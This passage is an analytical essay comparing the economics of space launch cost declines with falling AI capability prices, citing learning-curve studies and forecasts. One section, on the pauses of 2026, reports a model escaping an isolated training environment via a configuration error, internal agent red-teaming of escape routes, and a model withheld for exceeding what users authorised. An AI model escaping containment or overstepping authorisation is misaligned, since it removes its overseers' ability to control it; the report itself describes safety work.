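| Public money | Governments funded the wrong projects in the wrong way | Companies with well-designed government contracts succeed, and others fail |

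### Weak incentives and protected suppliers

By 1996, engineers had published the causes of high launch costs and remedies for them, but costs stayed high for more than a decade afterward. Jones concludes from this delay that institutions kept costs from falling. Government customers needed reliability and had little reason to press their suppliers on price. Jones also quotes a 2017 Air University report, which argued that NASA had reason to keep the Shuttle's large workforce because its support in Congress depended on jobs.

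If established suppliers could have cut their costs earlier, they should have done so quickly once a rival appeared, and ULA did. It lowered the price of the Atlas V by about a third in 2017 without changing the rocket, and it developed a cheaper rocket, Vulcan, to replace the Atlas and the Delta. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) reports that the government ordered 11 Vulcan launches in 2023 at an average of $3,293 per kilogram of capacity, compared with $3,317 for the Falcon 9 that year. An established company could therefore match SpaceX's price when it had to, although the government had committed about $1.2 billion to Vulcan's development.

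But incentives do not explain the whole stall. The prices the Air Force expected to pay still rose even though Boeing and Lockheed Martin competed for fixed-price launches from 1998. Beal and Kistler could have kept any money they saved, but neither reached orbit. If the Proton's reported cost is accurate, a Soviet industry with no commercial customers to win built one of the cheapest rockets of the twentieth century.

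### Too little demand to repay reuse

The earlier reuse calculation supports the view of ArianeGroup's Alain Charmeau that ten launches a year were too few to make reuse worthwhile. The Shuttle, Boeing's factory in Decatur and Kistler's K-1 all depended on launches that never happened.

The timing is a problem for this explanation. Terzi and Nicoli found that the payload launched worldwide grew by an average of 4 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, and has grown by 31 percent a year since 2020. SpaceX had made most of its price cut by 2014, with an expendable rocket that flew fewer than four times a year. Low demand explains why reuse had to wait for a company with enough launches, but not why the first Falcon 9 was cheap.

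Demand also depended on price. Starlink would have been unaffordable at the launch prices of 2000, so some of the missing demand was a result of high launch costs as well as a cause of them.

### Technology that was not ready

Some of the failures before 2010 were plainly technical. The National Aero-Space Plane needed engines that had never flown, and the X-33's composite tank failed on a test stand. SpaceX also had better tools than earlier companies. Jones cites a source that called its automated manufacturing equipment unheard of in an industry that still assembled most parts by hand. Landing a booster required relighting its engines as it fell back through the atmosphere, which SpaceX first did in 2013.

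The first Falcon 9 was expendable and needed little of this. It was consistent with the advice in Wertz and Larson's 1996 handbook to use fewer parts, leave larger margins and adopt industrial production methods. The DC-X had landed using its engines in 1993, though only from low altitude and speed.

New technology should also have helped several companies at once, but Blue Origin recovered its first orbital booster almost ten years after SpaceX. This is only moderate evidence against new technology as the explanation, because most other companies launched too rarely to want a reusable booster.

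Technology is a better explanation for why no vehicle that returned from orbit, apart from the Shuttle's orbiters, had become a routinely reusable launcher by December 2026, even though SpaceX was trying hard to build one.

### Public money and contracts

Su and colleagues point out that NASA paid for a large part of the Falcon 9's development, although it could have sent cargo on reliable and fairly cheap Russian Soyuz rockets. They see this as an example of a government purchase that shapes the future market. Terzi and Nicoli tested their cost data for a sudden change in trend and found one in 2010, which they link to the Falcon 9 and NASA's COTS programme. Their test cannot separate the effect of NASA's money from that of SpaceX's engineering.

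A shortage of public money cannot explain the earlier stall, because governments had spent far more on projects that did not make launch cheap. NASA also spent more than $21.2 billion on its own heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, between 2011 and 2021, according to *How to Solve Big Problems* (2022), which compares one-off projects with repeatable designs. That is more than 50 times what SpaceX spent developing the Falcon 1 and the first Falcon 9. The Space Launch System is much larger than a Falcon 9, but even the Falcon Heavy cost only $500 million to $750 million to develop.

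Supporters of NASA's approach can reply that the type of contract matters more than the amount of money. But only one of the three companies that won COTS agreements produced a cheap rocket.

### Does practice make rockets cheaper?

All four explanations leave room for another process, in which companies learn to build rockets more cheaply by building more of them. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that costs tend to fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Terzi and Nicoli fitted this rule to their 4,405 launches:

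$$\log c_t = \theta + \beta \log M_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the average cost per kilogram in year $t$, $M_t$ is the total payload capacity launched up to that year, and $\theta$ is a constant. They estimated $\beta$ at about −0.34. Doubling $M_t$ therefore cuts the cost by about 21 percent, since $2^{-0.34} \approx 0.79$.

| What they measured | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|
| All rockets, 1960–2025 | 21.2% |
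| All rockets, Cold War | 17% |
| All rockets, since the Cold War | about 44% |
| Within a rocket family, whole period | about 6% |
| Within a rocket family, since the Cold War | 8% |

By comparison, solar panel costs fell by 20.2 percent per doubling between 1975 and 2019, and transatlantic freight costs by 15.5 percent after the introduction of steamships.

The rates within families are much lower because they leave out the effect of switching to a different rocket. At 6 percent per doubling, the cumulative payload of a rocket family would have to grow more than 2,000-fold before its cost halved.

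Terzi and Nicoli also split the fall in average cost into a part that happened within families and a part due to reallocation. The method, called a Bennett decomposition, uses each family's cost $c_i$ and its share of the payload $w_i$:

$$\Delta C = \sum_i \bar{w}_i\,\Delta c_i + \sum_i \bar{c}_i\,\Delta w_i$$

$C$ is the average cost across all families, $\Delta$ means the change between two dates, and a bar means the average of the values at those dates. The first sum measures cost changes within families, and the second measures reallocation. The table extends the earlier example of two rockets by letting their costs also change.

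| | Start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive rocket, per kg | $20,000 | $22,000 | $19,000 |
| Cheap rocket, per kg | $5,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Cheap rocket's share of payload | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Average cost per kg | $17,000 | $12,400 | $10,000 |
| Change within families | – | +$1,600 | −$1,000 |
| Change from reallocation | – | −$6,200 | −$6,000 |

In outcome A, both rockets become more expensive, but the average falls because customers move to the cheaper one. Terzi and Nicoli found this pattern in the period before 1995. Since then, the record looks more like outcome B, with some savings within rocket families and larger savings from customers moving to cheaper families.

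However, reallocation includes both customers moving to a cheap rocket that already exists and a new rocket entering the market. The Falcon 9 had no cost before 2010 to compare with, so its arrival counts as reallocation, even though it was the most important new design of the period. The result is therefore compatible with rapid technical progress, but it suggests that this progress came mostly from replacing old rockets and much less from practice at building them.

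### How far to trust the curve

Terzi and Nicoli take the increase from 17 to 44 percent per doubling after the Cold War as a first sign that competition between states did less to lower costs than the later period of cooperation and private companies. But part of the increase could come from slower doublings rather than from costs falling faster each year, because doublings take longer as the total grows. If costs fall by 3 percent a year, they fall by 9 percent per doubling when the total doubles every three years, and by 37 percent when it doubles every fifteen.

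The curve's good fit also doesn't show that volume lowers costs, because a steady fall over time fits the data since 2000 almost as well. Cumulative payload accounts for 95 percent of the variation in cost over those years (both in logarithms), and the steady fall accounts for 91 percent.

Lower launch costs may also increase launch volume. SpaceX accounts for about 75 percent of the payload launched each year, mostly for Starlink, which depends on launches already being cheap. Costs and volume would follow a similar curve even if SpaceX learned nothing from the extra launches.

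The study also counts every rocket as full, which substantially lowers its estimate of cost per kilogram. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the study, *space cargo costs set to plummet*, puts the mass sent into orbit in 2025 at about 4,900 tonnes. SpaceX's share of that would be roughly 3,700 tonnes, but the company reported only 2,213 in its prospectus, so the average cost per kilogram delivered was well above $3,868.

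Leaving out development costs also favours rockets that were expensive to develop. Starship has cost more than 35 times as much to develop as the Falcon 9, according to figures in Telegraph India's *SpaceX invests over $15 billion in Starship in push for airline-like rocketry*. A Starship that was cheap to build would lower the average even if SpaceX never recovered its investment.

The stall is perhaps the best evidence against treating the curve as a law. Cumulative payload kept rising from the early 1970s to the early 1990s, but the average cost hardly changed.

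### A model of competition and learning

Su and colleagues tried to separate the effects of learning, competition and government purchasing with a model of the American market. In the model, companies bid twenty times a year for a possible government launch, and the government picks a rocket or decides not to launch. Each rocket has a stock of experience that grows with launches and halves after a year without any. More experience makes the rocket cheaper to build and more reliable. The government looks ahead, so it may pay extra now to make later launches cheaper and more reliable.

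They divided the record into three periods: Boeing against Lockheed Martin from 2002 to 2006, ULA alone from 2007 to 2016, and ULA against SpaceX from 2017 to 2023. Changes in prices and launches between these periods helped them estimate how the government values price and experience. They then reran the model with different market conditions.

The reliability effect has good support. Using 1,934 government launches worldwide, Su and colleagues found that doubling a rocket's launches over the previous two years cuts its risk of failure by about a third. They could not observe the companies' costs, so they assumed that costs fall 15 percent with each doubling of experience, in line with NASA's figures for aerospace. That rate is about twice what Terzi and Nicoli found within rocket families, although the two studies measure experience differently. Su and colleagues report similar conclusions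 when they assume that experience has no effect on cost.

The table shows their simulated results for 2016, in 2010 dollars. The government's gain is the value it gets from the launches minus what it pays for them.

| Market | Price per kg | Government launches a year | Government's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULA as a monopoly | $10,630 | 8.6 | $420 million |
| Boeing and Lockheed Martin still competing | $10,110 | 3.8 | $300 million |
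| ULA, without shared experience between its rockets | $10,170 | 2.9 | $290 million |

In the model, the merger raises prices, but each Atlas launch now also adds to experience with the Delta, and the government buys more launches. Su and colleagues conclude that the FTC was right to allow the merger. The third row shows that this conclusion depends entirely on the shared experience.

There is good reason to doubt this conclusion. The average price in their data rose by 34 percent after the merger, from $8,240 to $11,040 per kilogram, while the model produces a rise of only 8 percent. The merger didn't cause all of the actual increase, since Boeing and Lockheed Martin had set their earlier prices when they expected many commercial customers. But the model misses most of the increase, so it may still understate the harm.

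The prices also exclude the annual readiness payments to ULA, which by Musk's figure rose by about $650 million after the merger. If a lack of competition caused even a fifth of that increase, that fifth would cancel out the $120 million yearly gain in the table.

The number of launches is doubtful too. Launch is a small part of the cost of a military satellite, so the government seems unlikely to have bought fewer than half as many launches if the companies had stayed separate. When the model's government ignores the future and buys from two competing companies, it launches only about once every eight years, though a real government would need its satellites.

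The results for SpaceX are easier to believe. In the model, the government's present and future launches are worth $20.7 billion in 2017 with SpaceX in the market, compared with $12.8 billion if ULA had remained alone. Competition also roughly doubles the yearly chance that ULA introduces a new rocket, from 7 to 15 percent. However, most of the government's gain comes out of ULA's profits. When those profits are included, the combined value is $4.5 billion lower with SpaceX than without it, although this leaves out Starlink and other commercial launches.

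The model also gives a rough comparison of the effects of experience and design. An Atlas V costs $16,600 per kilogram with the least experience and $8,800 with the most, so experience nearly halves the cost. SpaceX's price of about $3,400 and estimated margin of 77 percent imply a cost of around $800, one eleventh of the Atlas V's lowest cost. In today's money, that $800 is about $1,200, close to the earlier estimate of $1,000 for a frequently flown Falcon 9. These costs are inferred from prices, but the gap is far too large for experience alone to explain.

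The model takes SpaceX's arrival and its low costs as given, so it can show what competition did after 2016 but not why a low-cost competitor appeared. Its results are also more favorable to state control than the weak-incentives explanation would suggest. Su and colleagues calculate that a government running both ULA rockets at cost would do better than one buying from the monopoly, unless state control raised production costs by more than about 38 percent.

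### Which explanation fits best

Comparing companies gives a better test than asking which explanation sounds most plausible, because several of them worked under similar conditions.

| Company | Could keep its savings | Public development money | Government customer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beal, 1997–2000 | Yes | None | None | Closed without a launch |
| Kistler, 1993–2003 | Yes | Little | None | Bankrupt without a launch |
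| Boeing and Lockheed Martin, 1998–2005 | Yes, under fixed prices | $500 million contracts | Air Force | Reliable but expensive rockets |
| Orbital Sciences, from 2008 | Yes | $170 million at first | NASA | Cargo deliveries more expensive than SpaceX's |
| SpaceX, from 2006 | Yes | $278 million at first | NASA | Falcon 9 |

Beal and Kistler had strong incentives but no government customer, and neither survived. This supports the view that SpaceX needed NASA. But Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Orbital had public money, fixed prices and a customer, and none of them built a cheap rocket. Those conditions gave SpaceX the chance to build one but didn't ensure that it would.

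The remaining difference lies in how SpaceX designed and built the rocket. The company started from scratch, chose simple parts over performance, made most of them itself and kept its staff small. Weak incentives best explain why established suppliers did not do the same for so long, given that ULA changed course when it began losing contracts. Low demand explains why they did not pursue reuse, and technical limits explain why the more ambitious projects failed. With only one clear success, nobody can say how likely another company would have been to build a cheap rocket in SpaceX's place.

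### Forecasts to 2040

The same disagreement about causes affects forecasts, because a forecaster has to decide what will make costs fall.

| Forecast | Date | Per kg to LEO | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terzi and Nicoli, central | 2030 | $1,600, cost | World launch capacity grows 13.3% a year |
| Terzi and Nicoli, central | 2040 | $300, cost | The same |
| Terzi and Nicoli, most cautious | 2040 | about $970, cost | Slower growth |

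For the $300 forecast, Terzi and Nicoli used a rate estimated from the years since 2010, which is steeper than the headline rate of 21.2 percent per doubling. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose all the rockets launched by 2025 had a combined capacity of 40,000 tonnes, or about nine tonnes each. Growth of 13.3 percent a year would add some 230,000 tonnes by 2040, so the total would double about 2.75 times.

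| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost per kg in 2040 |
|---|---|
| 21.2%, the rate since 1960 | about $2,000 |
| 44%, the rate since the Cold War | about $800 |
| 60%, the rate needed to reach the forecast | $300 |

At the reported growth rates, about 24,000 of those 40,000 tonnes date from after 2010. The steep rate would then be based on only about one and a half doublings, mostly by one company, and the forecast extends it over nearly three more.

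Terzi and Nicoli tested their method by fitting it to data up to 2015 and forecasting the next ten years. The best version assumed that payload would grow at its 30-year average, and its predictions stayed within the margin of error until 2023. Overall, the method tended to overestimate costs, so they regard their forecasts as conservative. The result is encouraging, but the test covers only the decade in which SpaceX began reusing boosters and launching Starlink. Extending the steep fall of the 1960s would have produced wrong forecasts for the next twenty years.

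They also list reasons why costs or prices might fall more slowly. SpaceX could use its dominance to charge more, space debris could limit launches, and governments could return to expensive national rockets for security. A return to national rockets would raise the average cost considerably, because so much of the past decline came from launches moving to cheaper rockets.

Google researchers Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. They studied launch prices in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* because they want to put AI data centres in orbit. They found that SpaceX's prices had fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass it had launched doubled. Starting from the Falcon Heavy's price of $1,800 per kilogram, when SpaceX had launched 400 tonnes, they projected a price under $200 by about 2035.

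If costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of the total tonnage launched, a ninefold fall requires almost ten doublings, or about 370,000 more tonnes. That would take 1,800 Starship launches carrying 200 tonnes each, or 180 a year for ten years. Starship had flown four times in 2026 by early December, and its first orbital flight carried about 52 tonnes.

The result depends heavily on the starting point, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge. SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes by March 2026. On their curve, the price should already have fallen to about $700 per kilogram, but a customer with a heavy load on a Falcon 9 still pays about $4,200. If the curve started from $1,800 per kilogram at 7,400 tonnes, SpaceX would have to launch nearly 7 million more tonnes to reach $200. SpaceX's cost per launch has fallen much further than its prices, so the curve may describe its costs better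 than its prices.

In their slower case, SpaceX launches 104,000 tonnes by the mid-2030s, at a price of about $300 per kilogram. Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast implies almost exactly the same tonnage for the whole world by 2035, but at a cost of around $700 per kilogram. The two studies therefore differ by more than a factor of two on how expensive launch would be given nearly the same tonnage.

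Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also estimated Starship's cost from its parts. They got about $460 per kilogram if SpaceX reuses nothing and less than $60 if every part flies ten times. With ten flights, the price would be under $250 per kilogram even at a 75 percent profit margin. This method is more informative than the curve because engineers can check each assumption. The weakest assumption is that refurbishment costs about 1 percent of the vehicle's price. They extrapolated that figure from the Falcon 9, whose upper stage is never recovered.

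SpaceX told bankers that it aims to cut launch costs by 99 percent with Starship, according to *SpaceX forecasts plummeting launch costs* (Forrester, 2026). That would mean $185 per kilogram if the baseline is the historical average of $18,500, or $27 if the baseline is the Falcon 9's cost.

More launches of existing rockets would not bring costs near any of these figures. Terzi and Nicoli found that costs within rocket families fell 8 percent per doubling. At that rate, a fall from $3,868 to $300 would take about 31 doublings. The forecasts depend on Starship, or another new rocket, being far cheaper to fly than the Falcon 9.

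## Whether AI development has the conditions that stalled launch

Weak incentives kept established launch companies from cutting costs, a shortage of payloads held back reuse, and technical limits prevented the most ambitious designs from working. Any of these could in principle slow artificial intelligence too. Two earlier comparisons of AI with rockets don't address the cost of reaching orbit. The roboticist Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, likens human-level intelligence to the Moon and argues that nobody will get there in a winged aircraft. Unmitigated Risk's *The Illusion of Constant Acceleration* contrasts Apollo with Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme, and concludes that progress depends on focus and urgency as much as on technology. The comparison that follows is therefore an inference from the two histories, and it needs a measure of AI progress that matches cost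 per kilogram.

### A measure that matches cost per kilogram

Carrying a kilogram to low orbit is the same service whether a Titan or a Falcon 9 does it. The closest equivalent in AI is the price of a fixed capability, such as answering 75 percent of the questions in a particular exam correctly. Records on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are a poor match. A laboratory can set a record by training a bigger model and letting it work longer on each question, much as NASA lifted 140 tonnes by building a bigger rocket.

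*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this matters. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. The paper multiplies the tokens each model used on a test by their price, and finds that the cost of running the best models rose three- to eighteenfold a year. At a constant cost, scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, improved only about half as fast. Rising costs mattered much less on the paper's mathematics and programming tests.

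Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, got a more encouraging result for longer tasks. It estimated the length of the longest task that a model completes at least half the time for less than a set fraction of what it would cost to pay a person. That length grew about as fast as it did without a spending limit. Higher spending therefore explains only some of the records.

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. A record score doesn't guarantee useful work. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI's staff tried six models on their own tasks in November 2026. None of the models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard the staff expect of an employee.

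### How fast the price is falling

Three recent studies found that the price of a fixed capability is falling, but their estimates of the speed differ widely. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues studied models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, an August working paper revised in November, estimated the price of capability across the whole market.

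| Study | Period | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 2023–2026 | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 – November 2025 | Cost of running a benchmark on the best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 – July 2026 | List price per token at constant capability, all models | 1.7-fold (range 1.4 to 2.4) |

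Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices and estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores, then fitted

$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

where $p_{et}$ is the price of model listing $e$ in month $t$, $\theta_e$ is its capability, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_{et}$ is the error. The term $\delta_t$ captures how prices change from month to month when capability stays the same. It fell by 0.51 a year, which means that the price fell about 40 percent.

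The gap between 1.7 and 13 comes partly from averaging over every model on sale instead of following the cheapest. But Zhu also tracked the lowest price above two fixed levels of capability, the median and the 75th percentile of the models on sale in January 2025, and it fell only 1.6- and 2.3-fold a year. Both levels were low by 2026 standards, and older capabilities get cheaper more slowly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of a new performance level falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

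Zhu's prices per token also leave out any saving from models that need fewer tokens for the same answer. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish a decline. That result is weak evidence against the faster estimates, because it used token counts from a single date and covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's cost records.

The cheapest-model estimates are better for the comparison with launch, because the long stall was a lack of rockets cheaper than the best old ones. In AI, cheaper models keep appearing. In Roodman and Bye's example, a model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

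Even Zhu's slow estimate is very different from the launch stall. It is about the same rate as the fall in launch costs from Vanguard to the Saturn V, which works out to 1.6-fold a year on Jones's figures. That similarity is also a reason for caution, because a forecaster in 1968 would have seen eleven years of falling launch costs and no sign of the stall. Roodman and Bye's AI series covers about five years, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the part before 2023 is an extrapolation.

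Zhu's index rose 5 percent over the seven months from January to July 2026, though the uncertainty range runs from a 17 percent fall to a 32 percent rise. This period is too short to call a stall, particularly because the earlier decline came in steps when new models went on sale. Half of that decline occurred in two months, February and September 2025.

Those steps resemble Terzi and Nicoli's finding that costs barely fell within rocket families. The price of an existing AI model fell by only about 7 percent a year, and nearly all progress came from new models that offered more for a similar price. A stall in AI would therefore show up as a shortage of better new models, whatever happened to the prices of old ones.

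Comparisons of list prices over longer periods need more care. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price per million tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to 10 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is about fourfold a year, and the newer model is far more capable. But GPT-3 was a flagship and Gemini 2.0 Flash is a budget product. The same study lists prices as high as $150 per million tokens, so a different pair of models would give a very different trend.

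All of these figures are prices, which can fall because investors are covering part of the cost. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, raised this objection and suspected that the curve would be much flatter if it included the companies' losses. Investors may also have covered part of the cost for SpaceX's early customers.

Gundlach and colleagues offer a partial answer by looking separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none can charge much more than the computing costs for long. Prices for these models also fell quickly. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, Gundlach and colleagues attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and more efficient model designs. If that estimate is right, subsidies cannot explain most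 of the decline.

### Do buyers care about price?

The Air Force cared little about the price of a launch because its satellites cost far more. Buyers of AI pay more attention to price, at least for now. Zhu had usage data for 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. In 2025 the quality-adjusted price of these models fell about sevenfold when every model counted equally, and more than twentyfold when models were weighted by use. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but the larger fall in the weighted price suggests that customers moved towards better value.

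The sellers seem to believe it too. In November 2026 OpenAI priced its best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20 percent below the previous version, according to StartupCafe's *OpenAI a lansat modelele GPT-6.2 Astra şi Sol*. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, advertises lower cost and fewer tokens per task as well as better results.

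Some customers still pay a premium for the newest AI capability, which may be why its price falls so fast once rivals catch up. A launch supplier with a similar lead could keep charging a premium for decades.

Buyers could become less sensitive to price as AI gets cheaper. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a benchmark price leaves out failed attempts, checking, and the person who approves the result. Suppose AI accounts for a tenth of the cost of finished work. Halving its price then saves the customer 5 percent. By the formula for satellites, demand for the finished work would have to be ten times as responsive to price as it would if AI were the whole cost before a price cut raised the AI company's revenue. This is probably the most likely way for AI to run into the old launch market's problem. It would affect established uses first, since new uses often depend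 on a low price, as Starlink did.

### Are the suppliers protected?

ULA was the only supplier of large military launches for most of a decade. The market for AI models is much more competitive. According to Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's index, the capability record has passed from one laboratory to another 12 times since March 2023. Epoch counts 17 changes of the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, but this seems to include times when a company beat its own record.

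Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. By the standard formula for such ratings, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that users prefer its answer only about 53 percent of the time, which is too small an advantage for Anthropic to ignore its rivals' prices.

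There is much less competition in chips. Nvidia dominates the market, and Epoch reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, which gives sellers little reason to cut prices. Google is the strongest alternative. Its partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, which together had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Huawei is further behind. Epoch estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world.

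Politics is part of the reason. Epoch AI expects Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030 but thinks export controls will limit its most important ways of catching up. The launch agreements of 1989 and 1993 also divided a world market for political reasons, although they restricted what China and Russia could sell rather than what they could buy or build.

Cloud computing is another possible bottleneck. Most laboratories rent at least some computing from a handful of large companies, and several of those companies build their own models or own shares in a laboratory. The FTC worried about a similar conflict of interest at ULA, whose parent companies made satellites as well as rockets. The sums involved are growing quickly. Epoch puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

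Gundlach and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how a hardware stall would affect AI prices. If better algorithms account for a threefold fall in price each year, cheaper hardware and narrower profit margins account for the rest of the five- to tenfold fall, a factor of 1.7 to 3.3. Margins cannot shrink forever, but even if both margins and hardware prices stopped falling, AI prices would still fall faster than launch costs did in the 1960s. This assumes researchers could keep improving algorithms without cheaper chips to test them on, which is far from certain.

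### Is there enough volume?

The Shuttle and the Atlas V flew rarely, so their fixed costs were spread over few flights and engineers got little practice. AI companies instead struggle to find enough computing power to meet demand. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year.

Volume alone did not make rockets cheaper, though, so the number of new designs probably matters more. Terzi and Nicoli's data contain about 330 rocket configurations over 65 years, while Zhu's contain prices for 3,208 AI models over 31 months. Many of the AI models are minor variants, but AI engineers have still had far more chances than rocket engineers to try something and see whether it sells.

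Opportunities to test ideas are scarcer for the largest training runs. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, each of these runs will cost about 150 times as much in four years. Laboratories can test ideas on small models first, an option rocket builders lacked, but an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If runs become expensive enough, a failure would be as hard to accept as the loss of a billion-dollar satellite, and laboratories might become as cautious as the Air Force.

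Demand could also fall short of expectations, as it did for Boeing's rocket factory in Decatur. Epoch has asked whether there will be enough work for AI agents, because the data centres under construction could support more agents than the United States has workers. If there isn't enough, investment could drop sharply. But chips are easier to repurpose than rocket cores, and their owners would rather rent them out cheaply than leave them idle. Prices might therefore fall further at first, even as funding for new models ran out.

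### A single national project

Private companies choose most AI designs today, so AI has no close equivalent of the Shuttle and its political compromises. A national AI project could change that. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at all mental work. It proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI and cloud companies. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some form of project by 2027 or 2028.

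A single project could pool scarce chips, avoid training several similar models, and guard its results more closely. The Pentagon's main argument for the ULA merger was that two separate teams would get too little practice. That argument is weak for AI because the leading laboratories get plenty of practice.

The history of space launch suggests that such a project might be good at setting records but bad at lowering prices. NASA reached the Moon with the Saturn V, a rocket too big for any other customer. The Shuttle and the X-33 showed the danger of letting one organisation bet on one design, especially when there are no rival's costs to compare with its own. Unmitigated Risk describes how layers of approvals and local incentives can slow a large organisation even when everyone in it behaves reasonably.

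State control doesn't have to be expensive, if the low figures for the Soviet Proton are real. The effect of a national project would also depend on its form. If a government paid several companies for reaching milestones and let them keep and sell the results, it would be copying the programme that helped produce the Falcon 9. Merging the laboratories into one would recreate the protected supplier in a market that currently has at least six serious competitors.

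### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026 a model that OpenAI was training in a supposedly isolated environment exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot over the internet. OpenAI chose to stop training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then set teams of AI agents to work on escaping from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training on 1 October.

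Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI now intends to train its most advanced models without internet access until it believes its safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, nearly two months later. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace development, but by mid-November OpenAI was training and releasing its best models again.

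These interruptions were tiny compared with the launch stall. Epoch's index rises by 14 points a year, which is less than half a point in 11 days and about two points in the time between the withheld model and its successor.

A long safety pause in AI could look like the launch stall on a chart, but the cause would be different. ULA could have cut its prices earlier but had little to gain by it. A laboratory that pauses gives up revenue and usually wants to start again, so it needs a solution to the safety problem, not a stronger incentive. The closest event in launch is the 32 months without a Shuttle flight after the Challenger accident. A new competitor would be welcome in a market where suppliers had stopped trying to lower prices, but one that ignored a necessary safety pause would defeat the purpose of the pause.

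Safety rules can still end up protecting established companies, as the Air Force's preference for proven rockets did. This could happen in AI if governments or large customers accepted only models from laboratories with long safety records.

### How much cheaper could AI get?

Because propellant is such a small part of the price of a launch, critics of the industry could say confidently during the stall that large savings were possible, even if they didn't know how to achieve them.

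The nearest equivalent in AI is electricity, and it is a much larger share of the cost. According to the figures used for data centres in orbit, a kilowatt of AI chips costs at least $20,000 and uses about $3,100 of electricity in five years, so electricity is about 13 percent of the total. If the chips were free, computing would become only about seven times cheaper.

Physics allows chips to use far less electricity than they do now. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature. At room temperature, this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one arithmetic operation. If an operation erases 1,000 bits, the chip uses more than 200,000 times the minimum.

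But this calculation is less useful than the one for propellant. Rocket engineers already had engines that worked well, and the obvious waste was throwing them away, whereas nobody knows how to build a practical computer anywhere near Landauer's limit.

We also can't work out from a limit on arithmetic how much arithmetic a given capability needs. Brooks makes the related point that two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, because nobody knew how the energy of chemical reactions compared with the Earth's gravity. Nobody has found the corresponding relation for AI. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or about a cent's worth of electricity in a working day, so human-level intelligence is possible in living tissue with little power. This is weaker evidence about what silicon chips and today's training methods can do.

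Roodman and Bye's rates imply that the price of a new level of AI performance falls by 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. If the logarithmic rate of decline kept shrinking by the same proportion every two years, the price would eventually level off at about 1/4,000 of its starting point, with only the last factor of 20 coming after the second year. This projection is only illustrative because it rests on two rates, but it shows how each capability could reach its own price plateau while AI as a whole kept advancing, as long as new capabilities kept arriving.

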